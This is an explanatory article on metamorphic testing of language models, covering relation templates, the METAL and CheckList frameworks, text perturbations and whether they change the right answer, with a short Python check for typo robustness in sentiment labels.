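# Metamorphic relation templates for robustness tests of language models: equivalence and discrepancy relations

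## Testing a language model without knowing the right answer

Metamorphic testing is a way to test software without knowing the correct output. The tester runs the program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they would be if the program were correct. This expected relation is called a metamorphic relation. Computer scientists introduced the method in 1998 for conventional programs such as search routines and equation solvers. Researchers now also use it on large language models, the text-generating systems behind products like ChatGPT, because most of what these models write has no known right answer to check it against.

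### The oracle problem

Any test needs a way to tell a pass from a failure, which software engineers call a test oracle. The obvious oracle is a list of right answers. To test a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, people label a sample of reviews, and a script counts how often the program's labels differ from theirs. The oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or using one is impractical. This problem is older than language models. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the examples of numerical simulations and compilers, whose correct output for a given input is hard to work out in advance.

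Language models make the problem worse. Terragni (2026) argues in *From Untestable to Testable* that their answers shift with the phrasing of the input and their failures can be rare, so confidence in a model often takes millions of test inputs. Hardly anyone can pay people to label that many. Labelled data is also scarce, Terragni adds, because a team that writes instructions for a ready-made model never collects any, while a team that trained its own classifier had to collect it first and could use some for testing. Public benchmarks (sets of questions with agreed answers) help only where they resemble the application, which they often don't.

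Many tasks also have no single right answer. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, lists question answering, dialogue and code writing among the tasks with several acceptable outputs. Two careful people may disagree about whether a summary is right or wrong.

### Relations in place of answers

In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) started from a different complaint, that testers usually made no further use of tests a program had passed. Chen and colleagues proposed building new tests from these, on the assumption that the program still had a bug somewhere.

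One of their examples is a program that solves systems of linear equations. Swapping two of the equations does not change the solution, so the program should return the same numbers before and after the swap. Their deliberately faulty solver correctly returned (0, 0, 1/3) for a system of three equations, so substituting those values back into the equations would not have revealed the fault. When the second and third equations were swapped, it reported that the system had no solution.

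The usual textbook illustration, which Segura and colleagues call prototypical, is the sine function. Suppose a program returns −0.5365 for sin(12). Few people could say whether that is correct. But sin(x) = sin(π − x) holds for every x, so the tester can run the program again on π − 12 and compare the two results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program is faulty, and the tester has found this out without knowing the value of either sine.

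The vocabulary follows from the example. The number 12 is the source input, and π − 12 is the follow-up input, which the tester makes from the source input. The relation has an input side (the second number is π minus the first) and an output side (the two results are equal). In general form, for two or more inputs x₁, …, xₙ and a program f:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

If the input relation holds, the output relation must hold too. A violation is a test in which the input relation holds but the output relation does not.

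Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) correct some common misreadings of this definition in *Metamorphic Testing*, a later review of the field. A relation must involve at least two inputs. Checking that sin(x) lies between −1 and 1 is a valid test of a program, but it is not a metamorphic relation because it concerns one input at a time. The relation between outputs also need not be an equality. For example, adding a keyword to a search query should never increase the number of results. When Segura and colleagues tried this on Google, "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380, which satisfies the relation.

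Some relations do not split cleanly into an input side and an output side. If a route-finding program returns a shortest path from a to b that runs through c, then the shortest distances from a to c and from c to b must add up to the distance from a to b. The tester cannot write the follow-up inputs, a to c and c to b, until the program has returned the first path.

Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, have the same right answer under a metamorphic relation. If the program violates the relation by returning different outputs, at least one output is wrong, though the test does not show which. To prove this, let g(x) be the right answer to input x, which the tester usually does not know, and let f(x) be the program's output. If both outputs were right, then f(x₁) = g(x₁) = g(x₂) = f(x₂), which contradicts the mismatch.

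Passing a metamorphic test is only weak evidence that a program is correct, because the relation it checks is a necessary condition for correctness but seldom a sufficient one. For example, a sine program that returned 0 for every input would still satisfy sin(x) = sin(π − x).

Someone has to devise a metamorphic relation only once, and it can then serve as an oracle for any number of unlabelled source inputs. Terragni regards this as the method's main economic advantage.

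### From programs to language models

Researchers took twenty years to apply the method to language systems. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, searched the literature from 1998 to mid-2024 for papers that did so and stated their relations explicitly. They found three papers from 2018, the earliest, and fourteen from 2023. According to a count by Zheng and colleagues, work on large language models in particular grew rapidly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

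A language model differs from a sine program in that it has no fixed job. The same model can translate a sentence, judge its tone or continue the story, depending on its instructions. Its input therefore has two parts: a text, and a task prompt that states what to do with the text. Cho and colleagues change the text and hold the prompt fixed. If both changed at once, a difference between the outputs could come from either, and the comparison would tell the tester little. (How models react to reworded instructions is a research topic of its own.) With P for the perturbation, meaning the function that turns the source text into the follow-up text, the tester compares

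f(text, prompt) with f(P(text), prompt).

Cho and colleagues give an example from GPT-4 (gpt-4-1106) on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The premise was "A man is playing the flute into the microphone." The hypothesis was "A man is playing at a concert." The researchers asked GPT-4 which label applied and requested a one-word answer. It answered "neutral".

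The relation in this test is that paraphrasing the input should not change the label. The paraphrased premise was "The man plays the flute into the microphone", and the paraphrased hypothesis was "At a concert, a man is performing." With the same prompt, GPT-4 now answered "entailment". The input relation holds but the output relation fails, and a script can detect this violation by comparing the two labels.

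The script can detect that one of the answers is wrong without anyone knowing the right one, but somebody has to read the sentences to identify the mistake. Cho and colleagues did, and found that "neutral" is correct, since a man with a flute and a microphone might be at home.

This example is weaker than the sine example in one respect, because it takes judgement to decide whether one sentence paraphrases another, whereas sin(x) = sin(π − x) is a theorem. In this study a second language model, Hermes 2, wrote the paraphrases. The change looks harmless here: "performing" is slightly more specific than "playing", but the premise settles neither. If the paraphrase had shifted the meaning enough to change the right label, GPT-4 would have been correct to change its answer, and the violation would have been a false alarm, as many are in large test runs.

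### Robustness and accuracy

The flute test measures a part of what researchers call robustness. People use the word loosely. *METAL* (2023), a testing framework by Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023), in *METAL*, starts from a broad idea of reacting appropriately to abnormal conditions, and then makes it concrete with one kind of relation for changes that preserve meaning and another for changes that alter it. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmarking project, draws the same line under the names invariance and equivariance. Put together, robustness comes to two demands:

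- If the change to the text is irrelevant to the task, so that g(P(x)) = g(x), the output should stay put: f(P(x)) = f(x).
- If the change is relevant, so that g(P(x)) ≠ g(x), the output should respond: f(P(x)) ≠ f(x).

Here x stands for the text, and the prompt is held fixed. Whether a change is relevant depends on the task as well as the words. For example, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a customer's message to an airline changes the right answer to "where does this customer want to fly?" but not to "is this customer happy?"

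A lot of current work requires only stability. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, defines robustness as preserving correct behaviour under small or semantically insignificant changes. Stability is worth measuring, but a very bad model can pass a test that checks only whether outputs match. A model that answered "neutral" to every premise and hypothesis would never violate a paraphrase relation, but it would fail every test in which the right label changes.

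The responsiveness requirement is just as easy to satisfy alone. A model that picked one of the three labels at random each time would change its answer in two thirds of tests, regardless of the text. But it would also change its answer in two thirds of the paraphrase tests, where it should not. Each kind of test therefore helps expose models that can pass the other without using the text.

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the model's output f(x) equals the correct answer g(x). Measuring it requires labels, which metamorphic testing does not need. A model that was right on every possible text would necessarily be robust, but a test set contains only a sample of texts and usually not their perturbed versions. A model can therefore have high accuracy on the test set and still fail on many perturbed versions of the same texts.

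In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed from metamorphic testing to build tests for several language systems. Two of these, BERT and RoBERTa, were models trained to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. BERT was 91.1% accurate and RoBERTa 91.3%, but swapping two neighbouring letters in a question, an ordinary typo, produced failures in 18.2% of tests for BERT and 12.0% for RoBERTa.

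The models also failed in the other direction. If a tester replaces Donald Trump's name with John Green's in only one of two matching questions, the questions no longer match. BERT missed this in 35.1% of tests and RoBERTa in 30.1%. Both models are small and old, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. The gap between the two kinds of measurement is still relevant because it doesn't depend on a model's size.

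A model can also be robust without being accurate. A sentiment classifier that calls every positive review negative and every negative review positive has zero accuracy. But its output changes exactly when the right answer changes, so it meets both requirements of robustness on every input. More generally, any consistent relabelling of the right answers passes every test that checks only whether two outputs are the same or different. A few labelled examples would expose such a model, which is a good reason to keep some even when most of the tests are metamorphic.

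### Classification and generation

So far, "the same output" has meant the same word. That works for classification tasks, in which the model assigns a text to one or more categories from a fixed list. Hyun and colleagues' examples include sentiment analysis, toxicity detection (deciding whether a text is offensive) and sorting news articles by subject. In generation tasks, the model writes its own text, such as a summary of an article, a free-form answer to a question or a list of relevant information. *LANTERN* (2026) similarly divides its robustness tests into choosing from given answers and open-ended writing.

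Some generation tests are nearly as easy to score as the flute example. In *LLMORPH*, a paper on their testing tool, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) gave GPT-4o the sentence "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque" and asked which geological features glaciers form. The prompt told the model to use only the supplied information and to write "unknown" if that was not enough. GPT-4o wrote "unknown", but after the tool inserted extra spaces into the input, the model wrote "cirque".

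"Unknown" is the right response because the prompt ruled out outside knowledge and the supplied sentence gives only the place where a glacier forms. "Cirque" is true as geology, since glaciers do carve cirques, but the sentence doesn't say so. The relation can be checked without deciding which answer is right, because a few extra spaces should not matter on any reading of the task.

Most generated text is harder to compare. If GPT-4o had written "The text does not say" instead of "unknown", a word-for-word comparison would have reported a false violation. For a free-form answer, g(x) is a set of acceptable texts, and two of them can have almost no words in common. The tester then has to compare meanings, usually with a similarity score and a cut-off, and errors in that score can make the test result wrong.

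## How a template turns a requirement into a relation

Testers usually receive requirements as ordinary sentences, such as "typing errors must not change the verdict on a review". Before a script can test this, somebody has to decide what counts as a typing error, which texts the rule covers and how to compare two verdicts. A relation template has a slot for each of these decisions. The two most relevant templates here are a fill-in text from 2017, meant for software of any kind, and a set of formulas from 2023, meant for language models.

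### A template in words

Segura, Durán and colleagues proposed the fill-in text in *A Template–Based Approach to Describing Metamorphic Relations*, after some of them had reviewed 119 papers on metamorphic testing. Most of those papers described their relations informally, and many left out information that readers needed. Experienced researchers tended to give a relation a name, its preconditions and an example, while newcomers tended to describe it in the running text, often without defining the program's inputs and outputs. Few people had adopted the existing formal notations, probably because not everyone on a project could read them.

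The remedy was a sentence with gaps, modelled on a form that software engineers use to state the goal of a measurement. It has these parts:

- "In the domain of" introduces the kind of software. This can be as broad as "search engines" or as narrow as one version of one program.
- "where" introduces definitions of the variables and terms in the relation. It is optional.
- "assuming that" introduces the conditions under which the relation applies. It is optional too.
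- Each relation then gets a name. Several relations can share one set of definitions and conditions.
- "if ... then ..." holds the relation itself. The "if" part states how the inputs relate to each other, and the "then" part states how the outputs must relate.

The "if" part may also refer to the first output. In one relation for Google, the tester takes a website from the results of a search and repeats the search on that site alone. The new results should be a subset of the old ones. The template specifies what information to give but not how to write it, so a tester can use plain words, symbols or both.

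The slot for assumptions can decide whether a relation is usable. In another relation for Google, reversing the order of the search terms should return similar results. This relation applies only if the first search returns between 1 and 20 results, because search engines leave out some results of larger searches to save time. Without that condition, a tester would report those omissions as a fault.

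Segura and colleagues checked the template against 10 papers, written by 35 authors and covering 8 application areas. Three of the team picked 17 relations from the papers at random and rewrote each one in the template. The team then discussed what had been awkward, made small changes to the wording and repeated the exercise until every relation fitted. This is decent evidence that the template can express most relations, but no evidence that other people can use it, since its designers did all the rewriting and adjusted the template to the same 17 relations. They left for later both a study with outside users and the step from a filled template to running code. *Metamorphic Relation Template v1.0*, a technical report by Segura Rueda, Durán Toro and colleagues (2017), records the wording and its versions.

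### A template in symbols

METAL, the testing framework by Hyun and colleagues, comes closer to running code. It covers only language models, so its slots can be much more specific. There are six sets to choose from:

- *LLMS* contains the models. Each model M is a function that takes two texts, an input and a prompt, and returns a text.
- *Input* contains sample texts, such as reviews or news articles.
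- *Prompt* contains instructions, such as a request to summarise the text in five sentences.
- *Relation_OP* contains the operators =, ≤, <, ≥, > and ≠.
- *Perturb* contains functions P that turn one text into another.
- *Dist* contains functions D that take two texts and return a number for how far apart they are.

A concrete relation takes one member from each set it needs. Hyun and colleagues arrange the sets into five templates, each for testing one or more qualities of a model. These qualities are robustness, fairness (the answer should not depend on the user's gender, age, race or orientation), non-determinism (how much the answers vary when the same input is repeated) and efficiency (the time a model takes to answer). In the table, x is the input text, p the prompt, O a set of further outputs and α a threshold the tester chooses.

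| Template | What must hold | Quality | Type of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | M(x, p) = M(P(x), p) | Robustness to changes that keep the meaning | Classification |
| Discrepancy | M(x, p) ≠ M(P(x), p) | Robustness to changes that alter the meaning | Classification |
| Set equivalence | M(x, p) = o for every o in O | Fairness, non-determinism | Classification |
| Distance | D(M(x, p), M(P(x), p)) ≤ α | Robustness; efficiency | Generation for robustness; both types for efficiency |
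| Set distance | D(M(x, p), o) ≤ α for every o in O | Non-determinism; fairness in question answering | Generation |

The set templates compare one output with many. For fairness, the many outputs come from the same text with an added sentence about who is asking. For non-determinism, the tester sends the same text repeatedly without perturbing it.

The notation is loose for the efficiency relations. By definition, D takes two texts, but these relations need the difference between two running times, which can't be worked out from the text of the answers. Anyone implementing that row has to pass the times in separately.

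A bigger difference from the 2017 template is that METAL has no slot for assumptions. Its designers instead sorted the perturbations in advance by whether they preserve or alter meaning. If that sorting is wrong for a particular text, the error can't be detected from the formula.

### One requirement from start to finish

One requirement might be "Typing errors in a product review must not change the sentiment that the model assigns to it." A tester must decide exactly what most of its phrases mean before turning it into a relation.

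"Typing errors" covers swapped, missing, doubled and wrong letters. A perturbation function usually makes only one of these, so the tester might start by swapping two neighbouring letters in at most three words per review. "Product review" specifies the source inputs, which can be unlabelled reviews from a shop's website. "Sentiment" has to mean a label from a fixed list, here positive, negative or neutral, and the prompt must ask for exactly one of them. "Must not change" means that the labels for the original and altered reviews must be equal.

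Filled in with these choices, the 2017 template reads:

> In the domain of sentiment analysis by language models
>
> where
> - x₁ is an English product review and x₂ is the follow-up input,
> - S swaps two neighbouring letters in up to three words of a text,
> - p is a prompt that asks for the sentiment in one word: positive, negative or neutral,
> - M(x, p) is the answer of model M, in lower case and without punctuation,
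>
> assuming that
> - a careful reader would assign the same sentiment to x₁ and S(x₁),
> - S(x₁) differs from x₁,
> - M answers each text with one of the three labels,
> - M gives the same answer whenever it receives the same text and prompt,
>
> the following metamorphic relation should hold
> - *Typo-sentiment*: if x₂ = S(x₁), then M(x₂, p) = M(x₁, p).

In METAL's notation the same relation takes one line:

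M(x, p) = M(P(x), p)

Here M is the model under test (say, GPT-3.5 Turbo), x is a review, p is the same prompt as above, and P is the function *SwapCharacters*. The operator is "=", and the *Dist* slot stays empty because a script can compare two labels directly.

The first assumption matters most. It is that x and S(x) have the same right answer, or g(S(x)) = g(x). A mismatch between the two labels proves that one of them is wrong only if this assumption holds. It usually holds when a few letters are swapped, but not always. For example, swapping two letters turns "scared" into "sacred", a different word with a more positive meaning.

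A script can test two of the other assumptions as it goes. In Python, the whole check might look like this, with `model` standing for any function that sends a text and a prompt to a language model and returns its answer:

```python
import random

LABELS = {"positive", "negative", "neutral"}
PROMPT = ("What is the sentiment of this review? "
          "Answer with one word: positive, negative or neutral.")

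def swap_letters(text, rng, max_words=3):
    words = text.split(" ")
    usable = [i for i, w in enumerate(words)
              if w.isalpha() and len(w) >= 4]
    for i in rng.sample(usable, min(max_words, len(usable))):
        w = words[i]
        j = rng.randrange(1, len(w) - 2)   # keep first and last letter
        words[i] = w[:j] + w[j+1] + w[j] + w[j+2:]
    return " ".join(words)

def get_label(model, text):
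    return model(text, PROMPT).strip(" .\n").lower()

def check(model, review, rng):
    follow_up = swap_letters(review, rng)
    if follow_up == review:
        return "skipped"            # nothing changed
    before = get_label(model, review)
    after = get_label(model, follow_up)
    if before not in LABELS or after not in LABELS:
        return "no valid label"
    return "pass" if before == after else "violation"
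```

The code also contains choices that neither template required the tester to state. It leaves the first and last letter of each word alone, which keeps the text easier to read, and it skips words of three letters or fewer, so it never alters "bad" or "not". It also distinguishes a refusal or a rambling answer from a violation. A tester who made any of these choices differently would be running a slightly different relation under the same name.

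Hyun and colleagues give an example in which this kind of relation holds. The review was "A well-made product, does what it supposed to do", and the swaps produced "maed", "dose" and "supposde". The model labelled both versions positive.

METAL's example of a violation uses deleted letters instead. The model classified the review "Nothing - All good for purpose." as positive, but classified a version with "good for purpose" reduced to "od fr purpe" as negative. The formula is the same as before, with *DeleteCharacters* in place of *SwapCharacters*. If someone who saw only the damaged text would not call it positive, the first assumption fails and the model's answer is not an error. METAL's formula gives a violation either way, because it does not include the assumption.

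### Changing one slot at a time

Once the relation exists, replacing the content of a single slot gives a new one.

| Slot | New content | What the relation now requires |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 | The same behaviour from a different model |
| Prompt | Is this text offensive? | Typing errors must not change a toxicity label |
| Perturbation | Replace words with synonyms | Synonyms must not change the sentiment |
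| Operator | ≠ | Typing errors *must* change the sentiment |

The last row is nonsense because the slots depend on each other. The "≠" operator makes sense only with a perturbation that changes the right answer, such as replacing "good" with "bad". Whether the answer changes also depends on the task. If the prompt asks which language the review is in, the same replacement leaves the answer unchanged, so the operator must be "=". If the prompt asks for a summary, equality is too strict for any perturbation, and the tester needs the distance template with a threshold.

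A program can fill the slots in every possible way, but someone has to throw out the combinations that make no sense. Hyun and colleagues did part of this by choosing 10 of their 13 perturbations for each task. Reviews and questions are often one or two sentences long, which leaves little to remove or replace at the sentence level. They expected a few deleted letters to make little difference in articles of 10 to 20 sentences.

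METAL gets its 240 robustness relations by combining 10 perturbations, 6 tasks and 4 ways of producing the changed text. One way is to use a function written by the researchers, and the other three are to instruct PaLM, ChatGPT or Llama 2 to make the change. The instruction for letter swaps, for example, asks for at most three swaps per sentence.

METAL's total of 240 relations reflects how they were counted more than how much METAL tests. The requirement about swapped letters and sentiment accounts for four of them, and all four express the same expectation. The total also doesn't count relations separately for each model. Doing so for the three models the researchers tested would give 720. For fairness, they counted 21 relations, one for each description of the user, although these apply to three tasks and would come to 63 by the method used for robustness. Cho and colleagues applied 36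 relations with their tool LLMORPH, but the two totals don't show that METAL is nearly seven times as thorough.

### CheckList and its grid

METAL's grid has tasks on one side and qualities on the other. Ribeiro and colleagues had used a different grid in 2020 for CheckList, the method behind the tests of BERT and RoBERTa. Its rows are linguistic capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, handling of names and tolerance of typing errors. Its columns are three types of test:

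- A minimum functionality test uses short, simple texts whose right answer the tester knows.
- An invariance test changes the text in a way that should leave the answer alone.
- A directional expectation test changes the text in a way that should push the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

The tester goes through the grid cell by cell and works out what a test for each cell would look like. Empty cells show what hasn't been tested, which a list of perturbations can't do.

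"Invariance test" is another name for an equivalence relation. Minimum functionality tests are not metamorphic, because each checks a single input against a known answer, but they supply the few labelled examples needed to catch a model that consistently swaps one label for another.

Directional tests overlap with discrepancy relations but are not the same. If a tester adds an insult to a complaint about an airline, the sentiment score should not rise. It may stay the same, so "≠" would be the wrong operator, but METAL's "≤" would work for numerical scores. Other directional tests do require the label to change, such as when a tester puts a different person's name into one of two matching questions.

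The failure rates that Ribeiro and colleagues measured for BERT and RoBERTa are now dated, as is their user study, in which people working on language software wrote about twice as many tests with CheckList as without it and found almost three times as many bugs. CheckList's grid has stayed more relevant than these results. Zheng and colleagues consider CheckList the pioneer of this kind of behavioural testing and see LLMORPH as building on it.

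CheckList also often causes confusion about the word "template", because it uses sentence templates, which are sentences with blanks, such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]". With 3 negations, 4 verbs and 10 nouns, this template yields 120 sentences, including "I didn't love the flight". A sentence template can't test a model on its own, because it only produces texts and contains no second input or statement about outputs. A relation template produces relations, which can be applied to texts from any source.

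A tester can fill in the blanks of a sentence template to make a source input, then change only the noun to make a follow-up input. Under the equivalence template, the sentiment should stay the same. However, the blanks limit the variety of the texts. A model may handle all 120 sentences about flights and food and still fail on real reviews, which are longer and messier.

### Patterns for the output side

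Segura and other colleagues took a different approach for web interfaces, through which one program requests data from another. They used six output patterns: equivalence, equality, subset, disjoint, complete and difference. Each pattern specifies how the outputs must relate but does not restrict the inputs. *Metamorphic Relation Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a review of 75 papers on ways of producing relations, describes these patterns.

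A later catalogue gives examples of most of these ideas. Segura, Alonso and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Generation of Metamorphic Relations for Query-Based Systems*, describe it for websites and databases that people search:

- Asking for files over 1 MB or over 1024 KB should return the same items in the same order.
- Sorting London hotels by price or by review score should return the same hotels in a different order.
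- YouTube videos about pets in 3D should be a subset of all YouTube videos about pets.
- Completed refunds and cancelled refunds in one PayPal account should have no items in common.
- Short, medium and long videos on a topic should together make up all the videos on it.

"Equivalence" here concerns lists of items, so it is narrower than METAL's term, which covers any two outputs that should be the same. "Difference" can also confuse readers of both literatures. In the web patterns, it means that two outputs should differ in a specific set of items, whereas a discrepancy relation for a language model requires only that they not be the same.

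The subset pattern would be useful for language models too. Suppose a model has to list every city that an article mentions. If the tester deletes a paragraph, the new list should contain only cities from the old one. METAL has no subset operator, but a tester can express this relation by letting D count the cities that appear only in the new list and setting α to 0.

The 2022 work also shows when a tool can safely fill slots automatically. The tester describes each search parameter once, for example as a filter that narrows the results or as a sorting option. The tool then adds, removes and replaces parameters in existing tests. It produced hundreds of relations within seconds for sites such as YouTube and IMDb. Segura and colleagues report that it generates no false relations as long as the description is correct. This is possible because a filter narrows every search in the same way. The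 tester still has to declare exceptions. For example, if a site returns only the first ten results, changing the sort order changes which ten, so the sorting relation no longer applies.

The effect of replacing a word in a sentence depends on the rest of the sentence and on the task, whereas a search filter has a fixed meaning. This makes METAL's enumeration of relations riskier than the one for search filters, though the two look similar.

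### Language models that write the relations

To fill a template, a person still has to read the requirement and identify a relation in it. Since 2023, researchers have also tried using language models for this. Most of the measurements concern relations for ordinary software, so they are more informative about how well a model can read a requirement than about testing language models.

In *Towards Generating Executable Metamorphic Relations Using Large Language Models*, Shin, Pastore and colleagues (2024) gave requirements documents to ChatGPT. A single request for relations produced nothing meaningful, so they split the work into steps. ChatGPT read the document, picked out the sentences about inputs and outputs, then rewrote those sentences as relations. In a separate conversation, it was shown three worked examples and translated the relations into a small programming language made for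 the purpose.

One requirement for an online shop was that customers should be able to refine a search by criteria such as price and brand. ChatGPT derived the relation that adding a filter should reduce the number of results "or refine them to match the filters more closely". The first half is a good relation, except that a filter may well leave the number unchanged. The second half is too vague for a script to check until somebody defines "more closely". The generated code obscured this problem by calling a function named `moreRelevantResults`, which ChatGPT had invented and someone would still have to write.

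Practitioners at Siemens had a similar impression. Three of them rated 50 relations that GPT-4 had derived from four technical documents on simulation software. Two people rated 14 of the relations, which made 64 ratings in all:

| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relation is easy to understand | 49 | 12 | 3 |
| It captures a property that testing should consider | 41 | 10 | 13 |
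| It helps identify the expected outputs | 18 | 19 | 27 |

The last row matters most because the purpose of a relation is to help with expected outputs. One practitioner commented that most of the relations were correct and useful as reminders of what to test, but too generic to derive tests from. The documents may be part of the reason, since Siemens could not share its confidential requirements and supplied public technical papers instead.

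The translation into code seemed to go better. In a second experiment, GPT-3.5 translated ten existing relations about web security, and one of the researchers judged 107 of the 136 resulting statements (78.6%) correct. But a relation needs all of its statements to be correct, and the 29 faulty ones average about three per relation, so a person would probably have had to repair most of the relations before use. Some faults were trivial, such as a wrong symbol in an "if ... then" construction, but in three places the code never compared the two outputs, which is the purpose of the test.

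*Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (Zhang, Towey and colleagues, 2025) compares relations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the automatic parking function of a self-driving car. Experts scored five relations from each model on seven criteria, for a maximum of 35 points. GPT-3.5 averaged 22.2 and GPT-4 averaged 24.0. Two thirds of the gain came from clearer wording, while the correctness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.4 out of 5.

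The researchers then had GPT-4 write relations for nine systems and had a second copy judge them. For simple programs such as sine and sum, the judge gave every relation full marks for correctness. Human experts gave lower marks, mainly because many of the relations only restated what the program was supposed to compute. A team that used one model to write relations and a similar one to approve them would have missed this problem. The scoring rules are worth borrowing because they work much like a check for empty slots. A relation scores zero on every criterion if it lacks a source input, an input relation or an output relation, and it loses marks if its output relation uses words like "may" and "could".

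GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and later results look better. Zheng and colleagues report that SVPrompt-MR, which has the model check its own proposals and revise them after expert feedback, found all 44 relations that experts had identified for a nuclear-type thermal safety program, plus 24 new ones. With reasoning models, a workflow by Cañizares and colleagues (2026) generated over 99% correct follow-up inputs in three areas, including self-driving cars. Neither result shows what share of the proposed relations were invalid, which a tester would most want to know. Zheng and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from inventing relations to finding out which are true.

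### Decisions that stay with the tester

The template doesn't establish whether the assumptions are true, no matter who fills the slots. The typo relation is well formed whether three letters are swapped or thirty, though thirty swaps may make the review unreadable. Zheng and colleagues describe a tension in choosing a relation, since one that is too weak misses failures and one that is too strong produces false alarms. The tester has to decide how much to change the text, preferably after reading a sample of the changed texts.

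The tester also has to judge how much of the requirement the relation covers. The "typing errors" in the requirement included missing and doubled letters, and a model that passes the test for letter swaps may fail on those. Li and colleagues note that there is still little theory on when a set of relations is sufficient. They suggest choosing relations that differ as much as possible in the behaviour they trigger. By that standard, a tester with time for only two relations about reviews would do better to pair letter swaps with antonyms than with letter deletions.

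Neither template specifies which source inputs to use. A review that calls a kettle "fantastic" three times will probably still be classified as positive however it is misspelled, but the classification of a lukewarm review that depends on a single "not" can change much more easily. The same relation can therefore produce a low failure rate on one set of reviews and a high one on another, so a tester who reports the rate should also report where the reviews came from.

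## Text perturbations and whether they change the right answer

Every relation, including the typo relation, needs an assumption about how the perturbation affects the right answer g(x). This assumption determines which template a tester can use. X is the set of source inputs the tester has in mind.

- If g(P(x)) = g(x) for every x in X, the equivalence template applies.
- If g(P(x)) ≠ g(x) for every x in X, the discrepancy template applies.
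- If the perturbation P changes the right answer for some texts in X but not for others, neither template applies until the tester restricts X or makes P gentler.

*AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022), a paper on filtering out bad test texts, gives an example of a perturbation that changes the right answer. Deleting "not" from "I do not like the movie" changes the sentiment from negative to positive, so a test that expects the sentiment to stay the same raises a false alarm when the model correctly changes its answer.

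Exceptions matter more as models get better, so a perturbation that is good enough for testing a weak model can be close to useless for a strong one. Suppose P changes the right answer in 5% of texts and the model handles all of those correctly. If the model wrongly changes its answer on 20% of the other texts, about a fifth of the violations are false alarms. If it does so on only 2%, nearly three quarters of the violations are false alarms.

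### METAL's thirteen perturbations

Hyun and colleagues sorted METAL's perturbations by level (character, word or sentence) and by their effect on meaning. The examples below for deletion, l33t, spaces and swaps are theirs, and the rest are invented.

| Level | Perturbation | METAL's label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Replace characters | Preserving | kettle | kattle |
| Character | Delete characters | Preserving | for purpose | fr purpe |
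| Character | Convert to l33t format | Preserving | apple | 4ppl3 |
| Character | Add random characters | Preserving | kettle | kezttle |
| Character | Add spaces | Preserving | years | y ear s |
| Character | Swap characters | Preserving | made | maed |
| Character | Shuffle characters | Preserving | kettle | tektle |
| Word | Replace synonyms | Preserving | quick delivery | fast delivery |
| Word | Add random words | Preserving | quick delivery | quick lamp delivery |
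| Word | Replace antonyms | Altering | good handle | bad handle |
| Sentence | Remove sentences | Preserving | It boils fast. The lid leaks. | It boils fast. |
| Sentence | Replace sentences | Altering | It boils fast. The lid leaks. | It boils fast. Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet. |
| Sentence | Assign demographic group | Neither | (any text) | The same text, plus a sentence about who is asking |

METAL calls all seven character-level changes preserving because single letters carry no meaning, but changing one letter can turn "not" into "now". Adding random words can also change a sentence's meaning if one of them is "never". Even the demographic sentence, which leaves the original text intact, can change the right answer. For example, the answer to "Which vaccines do I need?" depends on the asker's age.

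Another problem with the labels is that they describe the meaning of the text, while the choice of template depends on the right answer. Huang and colleagues had crowd workers read 500 altered texts that had changed a model's output. The workers judged that 71% no longer meant the same as the original, but only 44% had a different right answer. So at least 27% of the texts had changed in meaning but kept the same right answer.

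### The same change on different tasks

Cho and colleagues catalogued 191 relations from 44 papers, covering 24 tasks. Their catalogue is the best source on how much a perturbation's effect on the right answer depends on the task. Each entry gives a change to the input, the expected effect on the output and the task for which a paper proposed it. The catalogue is also on Cho, Ruberto and Terragni's public website, *MT4NLP*, where anyone can propose additions.

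Equivalence is the most common expected effect, followed by "difference", the catalogue's name for discrepancy. The number 191 depends on how finely the original papers divided their relations. For instance, synonym replacement has separate entries for words in general, for nouns and for the premise of an inference task. Sentiment analysis has the most entries, 32, but 20 of them come from one paper.

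Whether changing the tense changes the right answer depends on the task. The catalogue lists this change under difference for yes/no questions and under equivalence for sentiment. The right answer to "Is Pluto classed as a planet?" is no, but changing "Is" to "Was" makes it yes. A film review that says the acting "was superb" is as positive as one that says it "is superb".

The entry for yes/no questions is too broad even within that one task. The right answer to both "Is Paris in France?" and "Was Paris in France?" is yes, so a model that gives the same answer twice is correct. Cho and colleagues used tense changes as an equivalence relation for three other tasks in their own experiments, including questions about a supplied text. When they reviewed a sample of violations from all their relations, they found only one, a tense change, in which the relation made no sense for its input.

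Whether capital letters change the right answer also depends on the task. In the catalogue, they should not change the answer to a question about a supplied text, but putting a review's nouns and adjectives in capitals should make its sentiment stronger.

Whether a perturbation changes the right answer also depends on the answer's format. Cho and colleagues point out that replacing "tallest" with "highest" keeps the answer to "What's the tallest building?", whereas replacing "great" with "superb" may raise a film's sentiment score. If the possible answers are positive, negative and neutral, both versions of the review are positive and the equivalence relation is sound, but if the answer is a number, the right answer may change. The tool LLMORPH uses a numeric answer, and Cho and colleagues set it to tolerate a difference of 0.1. It is unclear whether that is enough to cover the change from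 "great" to "superb".

Huang and colleagues give an example of an edit that preserves the right answer for one task but changes it for another. The edit replaces "home" with "cinema" in the text "I watched the movie at home, it was nice". The sentiment stays positive. But if the text is the premise of an inference task and the hypothesis is "I went out for the movie", the right label changes from contradiction to entailment.

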